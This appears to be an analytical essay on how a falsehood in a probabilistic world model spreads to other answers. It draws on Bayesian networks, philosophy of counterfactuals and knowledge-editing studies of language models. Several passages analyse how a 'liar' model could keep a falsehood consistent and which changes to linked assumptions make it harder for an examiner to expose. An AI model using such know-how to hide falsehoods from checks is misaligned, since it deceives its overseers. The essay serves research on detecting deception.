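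The method gives only an upper limit, so the true influence may be much smaller. It is least useful where the connections are densest. A variable with fifty direct influences may depend very little on any one of them, but its probabilities can differ greatly between the two most extreme settings of all fifty. When they do, the method almost never deletes the variable, and the limit is close to 1. *An Information-Percolation Bound for Spin Synchronization on General Graphs* (Abbe and Boix, 2018) proves a similar limit on the information that two points in a network carry about each other, which also holds for networks with loops.

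Loops can also stop a falsehood from fading. *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2018) studies layered networks in which each variable receives noisy copies of several variables in the layer before. If each variable takes the majority of three or more copies and the noise is low enough, even a very deep layer can reveal the original value. The layers need to grow only logarithmically with depth, whereas the levels of a tree must grow exponentially.

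Suppose clerks copy a yes-or-no entry from one register to the next. Each clerk consults three copies from the previous generation, misreads each with probability 0.1, and writes down the majority reading. If 94% of the previous copies are right, each reading is right with probability of about 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.85. The chance that at least two of the three readings are right is again about 0.94, so the share of correct copies can stay at about 94% indefinitely if each generation has enough copies. If each clerk consulted only one copy, the twentieth generation would be barely more accurate than a coin toss.

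In the registers with three sources, the dependence strength of any copy on the original entry stays at about 0.88. A shading of 0.2 in the original therefore moves the answer about every copy by about 0.18, nearly the full amount. For the influence to persist like this, the registers need strong links as well as loops. If the clerks misread a quarter of the copies, each link has a strength of only 0.5, and the influence of the original falls by at least a quarter with each generation.

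A chain of near-certain links can carry a falsehood a long way, even without loops. If each link has a strength of 0.99, a shading of 0.2 moves 298 answers by more than 0.01. A strict logical equivalence has a strength of 1, so the falsehood does not weaken as it passes through. The fixed totals in the earlier tables and the parity checks in the earlier codes were equally strict, though each tied together several entries instead of two.

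The number of connections is a poor guide to reach. With a shading of 0.2, a thousand answers that each have a dependence strength of 0.04 add nothing to reach, as in the leak example. But with the same shading, a statement with only three connections changes 3 × 298 = 894 answers if each connection leads into a separate long chain of links with a strength of 0.99.

Many weak links can together expose a falsehood. Suppose a thousand patients take a drug, and each recovers with a probability of 0.52 if the drug works and 0.48 if it doesn't. Shading "the drug works" by 0.2 moves the answer about each patient by only 0.008. But we would expect about 520 recoveries if the drug works and about 480 if it doesn't, give or take 16. The dependence strength of "most of them recover" is therefore about 0.79, and the shading moves that answer by about 0.16. If an examiner's list left out this question,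 the claim about the drug would look isolated.

An isolated fact with few, weak connections has a small reach, so the first claim is correct. The second claim needs an extra condition, because a densely connected fact forces a large rewrite only if its links are strong or many routes reinforce one another. Even then, the rewrite extends only as far as those links do.

### Traces of past events

Past events may supply many strong links. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) imagines that Richard Nixon presses a button to start a nuclear war, but the signal vanishes on its way to the rockets. There is no war, but pressing the button still leaves traces: Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, his gin bottle is emptier, a tape has recorded the click, the wire is slightly warmer, and light from the scene is on its way into space.

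Lewis wanted to explain why we think that changing the present would change the future but not the past. A few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain would be enough to make him press the button. Making the world exactly as if he had never pressed it would take a separate miracle for almost every trace, because rearranging the magnetised grains on a tape doesn't remove a fingerprint. Lewis concluded that an event usually leaves many separate combinations of traces, each of which is enough, given the laws of nature, to establish that the event happened. He called this difference between past and future the asymmetry of overdetermination. In an example he borrowed from Karl Popper, a wave spreads out from a point, and every tiny sample of it determines where it began.

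If Lewis is right, a liar who denies a past event but answers honestly about the present has many traces to explain away. But Lewis grants that most traces are too small, scattered or complicated for any detective to read. Light that left Nixon's window decades ago matters to Lewis's argument, but it adds to reach only if the examiner's list includes a question about it. Lewis also regards the asymmetry as a contingent fact that may hold only in our part of the universe and would not hold in a world with just one atom.

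Traces of an event don't strictly prove that it happened, as Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2001). In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. If we ran the laws of physics backwards from the exact state of the world at 8:05, the egg would uncook and jump back into its shell. This requires vibrations in the pan and waves in the air to converge on the egg very precisely. If we first moved a few molecules in the pan, the disturbance would spread to their neighbours and the waves would never form. The egg would sit in the pan, cooling and eventually rotting as we ran time further back.

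Nobody cracked the egg in this past. In the normal direction of time, the egg began as a puddle of rotten slime in the pan and gradually became fresh. Yet by 8:05 all the usual traces exist, including Gretta's memory of cracking the egg and her neighbour's video of it. These traces are all false, and apart from the few molecules we moved, nothing in this history breaks the laws of physics. So the laws and the traces together don't come close to proving that Gretta cracked the egg, even if there is no sign that anybody faked the traces.

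Elga's objection refutes the claim of certainty but gives a liar little practical help. A world model with sensible probabilities would give un-rotting slime an extremely low probability, so the traces would remain near-certain evidence. Elga's alternative past also preserves the present only by changing history. The region where events run the wrong way grows as we go further back, and is huge in the distant past. A liar who adopted this story could answer honestly about Gretta's kitchen at 8:05 but would have to falsify more answers the further back the questions went.

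Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, uses Lewis's idea to defend geology, palaeontology and other sciences of the past against the charge that they can't test their claims. She compares a researcher to a detective. A criminal must remove footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin and disturbed dust separately, since wiping away one footprint leaves the others. Researchers likewise don't need every trace of an event to work out that it happened. In rocks from the time the dinosaurs died out, they have found iridium, shocked quartz, tiny glass droplets, carbon molecules containing gases from space, and thick deposits of soot and ash. Cleland argues that even without the iridium, we would have excellent grounds for believing that a giant asteroid hit the Earth.

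She allows that the traces may only make an event highly probable, and Elga's objection doesn't rule out this version of the asymmetry. She doesn't work that version out, but a calculation shows what it would mean for a liar. Suppose the odds of an impact start at 1 to 1,000, and that five independent kinds of trace are each ten times as likely with an impact as without one. Together they raise the odds to 100 to 1, a probability of about 0.99. To lower this to about 0.01 without denying any of the traces, the liar must reduce the odds by a factor of 10,000. That means finding another explanation for four of the five, so that each is just as likely without an impact as with one.

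The liar could instead lower the starting odds to 1 to 10 million. This single change implies that large asteroids hardly ever strike, so it also affects what the model should believe about other craters. If all five traces came from one laboratory, a single accusation of fraud would be enough, as with the diary behind the three days in Lyon.

Traces also disappear. Rain washes away footprints, and someone who buys a house may have no way of knowing that a window once broke and was replaced. A falsehood about such an event can be easy to maintain, though not always permanently. The colour of dinosaurs seemed lost forever until palaeontologists worked out the feather colours of a small dinosaur, *Sinosauropteryx*, from fossilised packets of pigment.

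### Future events and general laws

A future event has left no records that could contradict a lie about it. Suppose somebody falsely lowers the probability that a house with faulty wiring will burn down next year. They must also change their answers about next year's insurance claim and repairs, but they can still answer honestly about the wiring. Cleland points out that a short circuit alone doesn't burn a house down, because a fire also needs something flammable and no working sprinklers. The liar can therefore claim that the sprinklers work and answer honestly about the other causes. Someone could expose that lie now by inspecting the sprinklers, but nothing can directly contradict the lie about the fire until next year.

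Some future events are much harder to deny. Astronomers expect a total solar eclipse over southern Spain on 2 August 2027. Nobody has recorded it yet, but someone who denies it must also falsify either the present motions of the Earth and Moon or the laws that govern them. The date of an event is therefore only a rough guide to how far the effects of denying it spread, which depends on how strongly the event is tied to facts already in the world model.

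General laws differ from both kinds of event because they apply to many cases at many times. Cleland notes that experimental scientists typically test regularities among types of event, whereas historical scientists investigate particular events. Lewis considers a rule for imagining that one event had gone differently, in which we keep history the same until just before the event, make a small change and let the laws run on. He objects that this doesn't work for "if gravity went by the inverse cube of distance", because that supposition isn't about any particular time. If somebody falsifies the law of gravity, the falsehood affects every period, however early.

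A law can cover many cases without changing the answer about each one. If the world model has recorded that a patient recovered, that answer stays near 1 whether or not the drug works. Only the answers about patients with no recorded outcome can move, each by just 0.008 in the earlier example. But together, the recorded cases are evidence against the false claim that the drug doesn't work. One recovery is only 1.08 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, but a record of 520 recoveries among a thousand patients is about 25 times as likely, and a record of 5,200 among ten thousand is about 80 trillion times as likely. A liar could leave all of these records accurate, but would then need another explanation for the total.

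## Why the number of changed answers is not the cost of the falsehood

Reach, the number of changed answers, doesn't measure how strongly the evidence contradicts a falsehood or how easily an examiner would find it, and these can matter more than the count. For example, denying that a drug works changes none of the patients' records, but ten thousand accurate records make the denial almost impossible to believe.

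The leaking pipe example shows the difference. The honest probability of a leak was 0.3. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if there is a leak and 0.1 if there isn't, so the honest probability of the alarm was 0.34. Suppose the model now gives 0.1 for the leak. As with the business trip, it can leave everything else alone, reason from the false value, or change how the alarm depends on the leak.

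### Changing one answer and nothing else

If only the answer about the leak changes, the reach is 1, however many facts depend on the leak. The model's answers about the leak and the alarm's error rates now imply a probability of 0.18 for the alarm, but its answer about the alarm is still 0.34, a gap of 0.16. If a thousand facts depended on the leak as strongly as the alarm does, one changed answer would create a thousand contradictions. A fact with a dependence strength of 0.04 would give a gap of only 0.008, which an examiner might put down to rounding.

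If the model accepted bets at the odds its answers imply, an examiner could profit from the gap. The examiner could sell the model a ticket for 0.34 euros that pays one euro if the alarm sounds, then use the odds from the other three answers to assemble bets with the same payoff for 0.18 euros. The examiner would gain 0.16 euros whether or not the alarm sounded.

The examiner can find the gap only by asking how the alarm depends on the leak, because answers of 0.1 for the leak and 0.34 for the alarm could both be correct if false alarms were common enough.

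### Reasoning from the false value

If the model instead treats 0.1 as correct and follows Jeffrey's rule, the alarm's probability falls to 0.18 and nothing contradicts anything else. Suppose the basement has a thousand such alarms, which sound independently of one another once we know whether there is a leak. All thousand answers fall to 0.18, so the reach is 1,001.

A common measure of how far a whole set of probabilities has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible state, take the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities:

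D(P′ ‖ P) = sum over all states of P′(state) × ln[P′(state) / P(state)]

The result is in units called nats, and it is zero only if no probability has changed. With one alarm there are four states.

| State | Old probability | New probability | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak, alarm | 0.27 | 0.09 | 1/3 |
| Leak, no alarm | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1/3 |
| No leak, alarm | 0.07 | 0.09 | 9/7 |
| No leak, no alarm | 0.63 | 0.81 | 9/7 |

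The two states with a leak share a ratio of 1/3, and their new probabilities add up to 0.1. The other two share a ratio of 9/7, and their new probabilities add up to 0.9. The divergence is therefore 0.1 × ln(1/3) + 0.9 × ln(9/7), or about 0.12 nats. We would get the same figure if we ignored the alarm and compared only the two values for the leak.

The proof for any statement E is the same. When its probability moves from p to q, Jeffrey's rule multiplies the probability of every state with E by q/p and that of every other state by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The new probabilities of the states with E add up to q and the rest add up to 1 − q, so

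D(P′ ‖ P) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

No other statement appears in this formula. Adding a thousand alarms divides the four states into a vast number of smaller ones, but the two ratios stay the same, and so does the divergence. Any other way of lowering the probability of a leak to 0.1 also changes some conditional probabilities, which can only increase the divergence, so Jeffrey's rule gives the smallest divergence possible. Flaminio and colleagues show that a closely related rule is minimal in a similar sense.

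One false premise can therefore generate a large, coherent set of changes without increasing the cost of the falsehood. By this measure, falsifying a densely connected statement costs no more than falsifying an isolated one with the same probability.

### What makes a false premise expensive

The divergence is larger when the evidence strongly contradicts the falsehood. Suppose three of the alarms have sounded, each multiplying the odds of a leak by nine, so that the honest probability is 0.997. Changing it to 0.1 gives a divergence of about 4.8 nats, roughly forty times as much as before. If the evidence had made the leak certain, the divergence would be infinite, because the false probabilities would allow states that the honest ones rule out.

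Falsifying the leak's probability before the alarms sound has much less effect. A model that starts from 0.1 and then updates on three alarms reaches 0.988, almost the honest answer. So connections do make a fact harder to falsify, but only if the model has observed the connected facts. Unobserved alarms add no protection, however many there are.

The way a training process scores errors can also restore the penalty for the falsehood. Suppose it penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the honest probabilities are right, the average extra penalty for using the false ones is the divergence in the other direction, D(P ‖ P′), which averages over the honest probabilities. This is about 0.15 nats for the leak and 0.073 nats for a single alarm.

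With a thousand alarms, the total extra penalty depends on how the process scores them. If it scores the complete state of the basement at once, the extra penalty is still 0.15, because the ratios cancel as before. If it scores each alarm separately and never reveals how the others turned out, it adds 0.073 a thousand times, or 73 nats, because it counts the same error about the leak each time. If it reveals each result before scoring the next alarm, the model soon infers whether there is a leak, and the total for all the alarms can't exceed 0.15.

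Errors about separate basements add up under any of these methods. Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, set out the general relation. The logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a series of independent observations is a sum with one term for each observation. When the model's predictions change, the average term falls by exactly as much as the divergence between the observed frequencies and the predictions rises. Suppose the alarm sounded in 340 of a thousand basements. A model that expects 0.18 loses 0.073 nats per basement compared with one that expects 0.34, so it considers the whole record more than 10³¹ times less likely. (How the Predictor's training loss adds up errors matters to Bengio and colleagues' argument for the same reason.)

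### Links that absorb the change

The false value can also stay in the model without changing the answer about the alarm. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, explained in the early twentieth century why this is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts his argument that physicists can only test hypotheses in groups. A prediction follows from a theory together with auxiliary assumptions, such as how the instruments work, so a failed prediction shows that something in the group is wrong but not which part. For example, the theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault found the reverse. Duhem held that this condemned the particle theorists' whole system without showing that light isn't made of particles, because the fault might lie in their assumptions about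 how water acts on the particles.

In the basement example, the auxiliary assumption is the false-alarm rate, the probability of an alarm without a leak. Raising it from 0.1 to about 0.278 keeps the overall probability of an alarm at 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.278 = 0.34. This repair changes only one of the two unconditional answers, the probability of a leak, whereas Jeffrey's rule changes both. But it disturbs the model more, with a divergence from the honest probabilities of 0.23 nats, about twice that under Jeffrey's rule.

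Adding a second alarm makes the flaw in the repair visible. Suppose both alarms have the same error rates and are independent once we know whether there is a leak. With the original leak probability of 0.3, the probability that both sound is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. With the leak probability falsified to 0.1 and the false-alarm rate raised, it is about 0.15. The repair therefore keeps the probability of each alarm sounding correct but makes the probability of both sounding too low. Adjusting the alarms' sensitivity as well can't fix this, because the probability that both sound can't exceed 0.164 as long as the alarms share the same rates and remain independent given whether there is a leak.

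The model can restore 0.25 only with a new dependence between the alarms. For example, it could include condensation that sometimes affects the alarms exactly as a leak would. The honest model gives leaks a probability of 0.3, while the false one gives 0.1 to leaks, 0.2 to condensation and 0.7 to ordinary dry basements. Every answer about one alarm or any combination of alarms then matches the honest model's, however many alarms there are. The same mixture gives the figure of 0.278, since (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1)/0.9 = 0.278.

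| Alarms in the basement | Alarm answers moved by Jeffrey's rule | Divergence (nats) | Alarm answers moved if condensation absorbs the change | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.12 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.12 | 0 | 351 |

The divergence rises as the number of changed answers falls. Absorbing the change produces a larger divergence with each added alarm because the honest model assigns an extremely small probability to hundreds of alarms sounding without a leak, while the false model assigns it a probability of nearly 0.2.

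A penalty based on what happens is much smaller. The states with a leak have lost two-thirds of their probability and no other state has lost any, so the average extra penalty is at most 0.3 × ln 3, or 0.33 nats, even with a thousand alarms. If nobody finds out whether the pipe was leaking, there is no extra penalty. A falsehood about something never observed in training can therefore persist without changing any observable answer.

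When both alarms sound, the honest probability of a leak is 0.97, but the model with condensation gives 0.32. A plumber who inspected a few dozen basements where both alarms had sounded would see which was right.

Some claims are linked so that changing the probability of one requires the same change in the other. "The pipe is leaking" and "water is escaping from the pipe" mean the same thing, so no explanation involving condensation can justify giving one a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.1.

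### A new rule or a local exception

Changing a link in a model requires choosing how widely the change applies. If the higher rate of false alarms belongs to this brand of alarm, it applies wherever people have installed one. In a house where the honest probability of a leak is 0.3, the probability that the alarm sounds rises from 0.34 to 0.46. If a thousand other houses have the same brand, the model changes its answers for all of them to keep one answer the same.

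A general link can have this effect inside a single network too. Salmani and Katoen (2023), in *Finding an ε-Close Minimal Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, describe a person who takes the same kind of COVID-19 antigen test twice. Both tests have the same error rates, so changing one of those rates changes it for both results. In their experiments, networks with shared numbers like these needed notably smaller changes to reach a target. Their measure counts a shared number once, though the change acts everywhere the number appears. A change to a general link would seem small if we counted altered numbers, even though it might seem large if we counted altered answers.

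The model could instead make an exception for this basement. Its answers about other houses would then stay the same, but the exception is itself a claim that somebody can check. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the law of gravity and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They tried the same approach with Mercury by proposing a planet called Vulcan, which turned out not to exist.

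Nobody has to choose the repair deliberately, because ordinary reasoning can produce it. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens for a failed prediction that refutes a central hypothesis h and an auxiliary assumption a taken together, without bearing on either in any other way. The new probability of h is

P(h) × [1 − P(a given h)] / [1 − P(a given h) × P(h)].

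Suppose the hypothesis h and the auxiliary assumption a are independent and each has an honest probability of 0.5. The failed prediction lowers both to 0.33. If someone had falsely raised h to 0.9 beforehand, the same failure would lower h only to 0.82 but a to 0.09.

In the basement example, too, a model that holds the probability of a leak at 0.1 and learns the false-alarm rate from a long record of alarms will settle on about 0.278, since that rate fits the record. A model that starts out reasoning from a false value can therefore end up with false links, even if nobody planned them to support that value.

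### Repairs that disturb a network least

Engineers have algorithms for the closely related problem of making a Bayesian network give a particular answer while disturbing the rest of it as little as possible. Chan and Darwiche measure disturbance by their limit on how far any answer's log-odds can move. In one example, a positive blood test and a negative urine test give a 90% probability of pregnancy, and the user wants at least 95%. The user can either cut the blood test's false positives from 10% to 5%, or cut them to 5.8% and also cut its false negatives from 30% to 19.1%. The first option moves one number's log-odds by 0.75. The second moves two numbers' log-odds by about 0.6 each, so no other answer's log-odds can move by more than about 0.6.

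Their algorithm works out whether each number in a table should go up or down, then shifts the log-odds of all of them by the same amount until the answer reaches its target. Equal shifts are best because any other solution would have to move at least one number further. Changing a whole table can also reach targets that changing one number can't. In the fire network, no single change to the alarm's table lowers the chance of tampering from 2.87% to 1%, but changing the whole table does.

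The algorithm can also spread a change over several tables. When people are leaving the building but there is no smoke, the chance of fire is 5.2%. To reduce it to 2.5%, the user could lower the initial chance of fire from 1% to 0.47%, or raise the initial chance of tampering from 2% to 4.39%. Changing both disturbs the model least, with fire lowered to 0.61% and tampering raised to 2.56%. The limit is then 0.745, only slightly better than the 0.76 for changing fire alone, and each extra table multiplies the computation the search needs.

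Peng and Ding (2012), in *Modifying Bayesian Networks by Probability Constraints*, minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. They start from iterative proportional fitting, which applies Jeffrey's rule to each target in turn and repeats the cycle. In the basement example, the probability of a leak is back up to 0.18 after the first round, then falls to 0.12 after the second and 0.104 after the third. The procedure settles with the leak at 0.1, the alarm at 0.34 and a divergence of 0.224 nats, slightly less than the 0.229 from changing only the false-alarm rate. To achieve this small reduction, it also raises the probability that a leak sets off the alarm from 0.90 to 0.97.

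In a larger network, this procedure can create dependences that the arrows don't allow. Peng and Ding therefore add a step that restores the arrows' pattern in every round. Their faster version adjusts only the tables near each target. On a network of 15 yes-or-no variables with 16 targets, the full method took nearly four hours and gave a divergence of 2.54, while the faster one took about ten seconds and gave 3.34. In a smaller example with two targets, ordinary fitting changed three tables with a divergence of 0.5708, while the local method changed two with a divergence of 0.5711. If the targets contradict each other, the probabilities in iterative proportional fitting oscillate without converging. Salmani and Katoen report that the method doesn't scale to large networks. Their own method handles about 100 variables, but can adjust only about eight numbers at once.

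Even the least disturbing repair may not be sensible. *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen about a lost soldier who is equally likely to be in red or blue territory. Red territory has two equally likely districts. She hears by radio that if she is in red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in the first district. The message seems to give no information about which territory she is in, yet minimising the divergence lowers the probability of red from 0.5 to 0.47. The paper argues that Jeffrey's rule can solve the puzzle.

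For the leak, the three ways of holding a false value compare as follows.

| | Answers moved | Links changed | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer changes | The leak | None | Asking how the alarm depends on the leak, because the answers then contradict each other |
| The model reasons from the false value | The leak and everything that depends on it | None | Records of leaks or alarms, because the answers agree with one another but not with the world |
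| The links absorb the change | The leak, plus answers about any other house to which the new link applies | The rate of false alarms, and with several alarms a new shared cause | Asking about alarms jointly if the model has added no shared cause, inspecting pipes after an alarm, or checking other houses |

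## How connected facts are, and what language models do when one is changed

In the basement example, we could choose how many alarms to add and how strongly each depended on the leak, but the links between real facts already exist. Researchers have counted these links in several large collections of recorded knowledge. They have also changed single facts in language models to see which other answers change.

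### Links per item

Steyvers and Tenenbaum (2005), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Semantic Networks*, analysed three networks of English words. One was built from the responses of more than 6,000 people, who read cue words such as "cat" and wrote down the first word that came to mind. Two words are linked if at least two people gave one in response to the other. The other two networks come from Roget's thesaurus, which sorts words into 1,000 categories, and WordNet, a database that links words to their meanings.

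| Network | Words | Mean links per word | Power-law exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word association | 5,018 | 22.0 | 3.01 |
| Roget's thesaurus | 29,381 | 1.7 | 3.19 |
| WordNet | 122,005 | 1.6 | 3.11 |

In all three, most words have few links and a few have very many. An exponent of 3 means the number of words with k links falls as 1/k³, so words with twice as many links are about eight times as rare. The best-connected words in the association network include "good", "food" and "money".

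These hubs pull the mean above what is typical. If the 1/k³ pattern holds from some smallest number of links, m, upwards, the share of words with more than k links is (m/k)². Half the words then have more than 1.41 × m links, while the mean is 2 × m. For the association network, a mean of 22 gives a median of about 16, and about one word in a hundred has 110 links or more. (This median is an estimate from the fitted curve, not a count.)

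A knowledge graph records facts instead of associations, usually as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Rome, country, Italy". Wikidata, a general knowledge graph that volunteers edit, held 1,624,567,397 statements at the start of 2025, according to *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026). *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025) counts 113,578,686 entities. If the two counts date from about the same time, Wikidata has about 14 statements per entity on average, though some give dates or catalogue numbers instead of linking to another entity. Specialist graphs can be similarly sparse. In the graph of mathematical research described in *The zbMATH Open Knowledge Graph* (2026), an entity has 9.89 links on average, and only about one in seven million possible links exists.

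Means and medians can rank the same graphs differently. *Knowledge Graphs on the Web* (2020) compares two other general graphs, DBpedia and BabelNet, which have similar numbers of entries for some kinds of item, such as mountains and lakes. For these kinds, DBpedia has a higher mean number of links per entry but BabelNet has a higher median, which suggests that a few entries with many links raise DBpedia's mean.

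Incoming links are especially uneven. Every person's entry in Wikidata links to the entry for "human", while an obscure person's own entry may have hardly any incoming links. *SQuIREL* (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026) rates entries on six features, including incoming links, references and translations. It uses the logarithm of the number of incoming links so that the extreme hubs do not distort the scores. Among oil paintings, 48% of the Brazilian ones fall into a group of sparse entries, but none of the French ones do. Brazilian paintings also have painters, histories of owners and places where they hang, so the difference may show only that fewer people have recorded these facts.

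### What a link count leaves out

Any two words in Steyvers and Tenenbaum's association network are at most five steps apart, and three on average. Getting from "volcano" to "ache" takes four. Steyvers and Tenenbaum gave every link the same weight, but a falsehood can change almost everything or almost nothing depending on how strong the links are.

Suppose we treat the words as statements and shade one of them by 0.2. As in the tree of delayed flights, the change stays above 0.01 for four steps if every link has a strength of 0.5, but for only one if every link has a strength of 0.2. Four steps are enough to reach most of the 5,018 words, while one step reaches only the 22 or so neighbours, or 0.4% of the network. (This follows only the shortest path to each word and ignores the others, which could add to the change or cancel it.)

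The strength of a dependence can also differ by direction. If a person picked at random from the whole world is the president of the United States, they are certain to be a US citizen, whereas the chance for anybody else is about 4%. The dependence strength of citizenship on the presidency is therefore about 0.96. In the other direction it is about one in 340 million, because only one US citizen is president at a time. A knowledge graph may record only one link between the two facts.

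Many facts that are probabilistically related have no link between them. An entry may list where someone studied and what their job is, but not how much knowing where they studied should affect your guess about their job.

### Facts that should change

We can also measure how connected a fact is by asking which other facts would have to change if it did, rather than by counting links. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) does this for edits that replace or add one fact. It defines an edit's ripple set as all the other facts that must be added, changed or deleted to stay consistent with the edit, and the edit's severity as the size of that set. Severity differs from reach, which can count any answer that changes, whether or not it should.

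Cohen and colleagues give moving Rome from Italy to France as an example of a severe edit. This also changes the country the Colosseum is in, the language people speak in Rome, and many other facts. Giving the singer Prince another sibling has a more local effect, changing who his siblings' siblings are, and perhaps their professions, but not who his mother is. Cohen and colleagues expect edits to famous entities to be more severe in general.

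But an edit can have more than one possible ripple set. Moving Rome to France could mean that the border moved or that the ancient Romans built the city somewhere else. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country. The problem is worse for facts that matter more. If the Moon were made of cheese, we would have to decide whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported that it was rock. Hase and colleagues point out that these edits are the most worth testing, but their consequences are the hardest to list.

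Cohen and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by limiting their benchmark, RippleEdits, to 54 kinds of relation and writing rules for each. They used three groups of edits. One adds facts that had only recently entered Wikidata. The other two make false changes, one to entities drawn evenly from across Wikidata and the other to entities with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. The test questions are at most two steps from the edit. Some check that the right answers change, and others check that unrelated answers stay the same.

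| Edits | Number | Wikidata facts about the subject | Questions per edit | Answers that should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent facts | 2,000 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 21.1 |
| Random entities | 1,000 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| Popular entities | 1,000 | 115.2 | 25.6 | 17.3 |

The popular entities in RippleEdits have almost nine times as many recorded facts as the random ones, but the benchmark tests only slightly more answers that should change for them. Even that difference comes from questions that use another name for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson". Without these questions, there are 12.6 such answers for a popular entity and 13.4 for a random one. RippleEdits therefore can't be used to confirm that severity grows with the number of links. It also doesn't show that popular entities have small ripple sets, because it samples only nearby facts of a few kinds.

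### What changes in edited models

Cohen and colleagues tested three methods that edit a fact by changing a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They counted only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Accuracy, averaged over the kinds of question, was between 38% and 66%. It was often higher when they left the weights alone and told the model to imagine that the new fact was true. With this approach, GPT-3 scored between 78% and 90%.

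Cohen and colleagues examined samples of 200 questions that edited models failed to answer correctly. Models edited with a method called ROME repeated their old answer in only 21% to 27% of these cases, depending on the model. In the rest, they declined to answer or produced something wrong or irrelevant. An examiner who only counted changed answers would include these errors in the edit's reach, even though none of them follows from the edit.

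Those tests mostly covered consequences that follow with certainty. Hase and colleagues wanted to test probable consequences too, so they built a small world in which they could calculate the right probabilities. They took entities and facts from Wikidata and made some facts depend on others, so that where a person studied, for example, affects what job they are likely to have. They generated 204 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of simple sentences about this world and trained a small language model on them from scratch. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. For each edit, they gave the Bayesian model the new fact as a large number of fresh observations, recalculated its other probabilities, and judged the language model against the results.

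In one case, researchers edited a language model to change the university it gave for Grace Stone Coates. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model gave the new university but did not give politician as her most likely occupation. It did not even assign a high probability to a sentence stating that the new fact "is true".

This was typical. When an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the model always gave the edited fact correctly but got the dependent answer right only 1% of the time. Its answers about other people hardly changed. Across all 5,000 test cases, accuracy on the second fact about the same subject fell only from 93% to 76%, so in most cases that answer did not need to change. The model had only 83 million weights, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do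 better.

The edited model resembles the model in the basement example that changed only its answer about the leak. The edit's reach is small because it failed to spread through the connections that Hase and colleagues had built between the facts. A small change in a language model's other answers is therefore poor evidence that a fact is isolated.

### Shared weights

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, found that overlap between the weights behind two answers is a good predictor of how far an edit spreads from one to the other. To measure this overlap, they calculated a gradient for each answer, which lists how much the answer's probability would change if each weight increased slightly. They then took the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right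 angles.

Calculus suggests why this should matter. Let g be the gradient of the edited answer and h that of another answer. If training moves the weights a small distance d in the direction of g, the probability of the other answer changes by approximately

d × |h| × cos(g, h),

where |h| is the length of h. When the cosine is 0, the other answer barely moves, even if the two facts mean the same thing. When it is close to 1, both answers rise together, even if they contradict each other.

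Qin and colleagues studied two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. Neither simply takes such a step, so the formula does not guarantee the same pattern for them. But on questions from RippleEdits, the correlation between gradient similarity and successful spread was as high as 0.85. The researchers tested two models, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B, and caution that the correlation does not establish a cause.

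Their examples show that edits can spread illogically. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a statement and its negation were very similar, so the two probabilities rose together when one should have fallen. When asked which language he speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". In Baichuan, a Chinese-English model, edits made in one language mostly did not carry over to the other. The gradient similarities were close to zero, although the same fact in two languages should have a dependence strength of 1.

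### Removing a fact

Making a model forget a fact raises a related problem, because the model may be able to deduce it from other facts. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) call a fact deeply unlearned only if it no longer follows from what the model retains. In their example, the fact to be forgotten is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. It follows from two other facts, that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, so the model must also forget at least one of them.

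They invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as birthplaces and jobs, and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. Removing a single relationship could require removing more than ten facts. There was usually more than one minimal set of facts to choose from, as there can be when removing a belief from a belief base. For more than half of the facts, their search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets.

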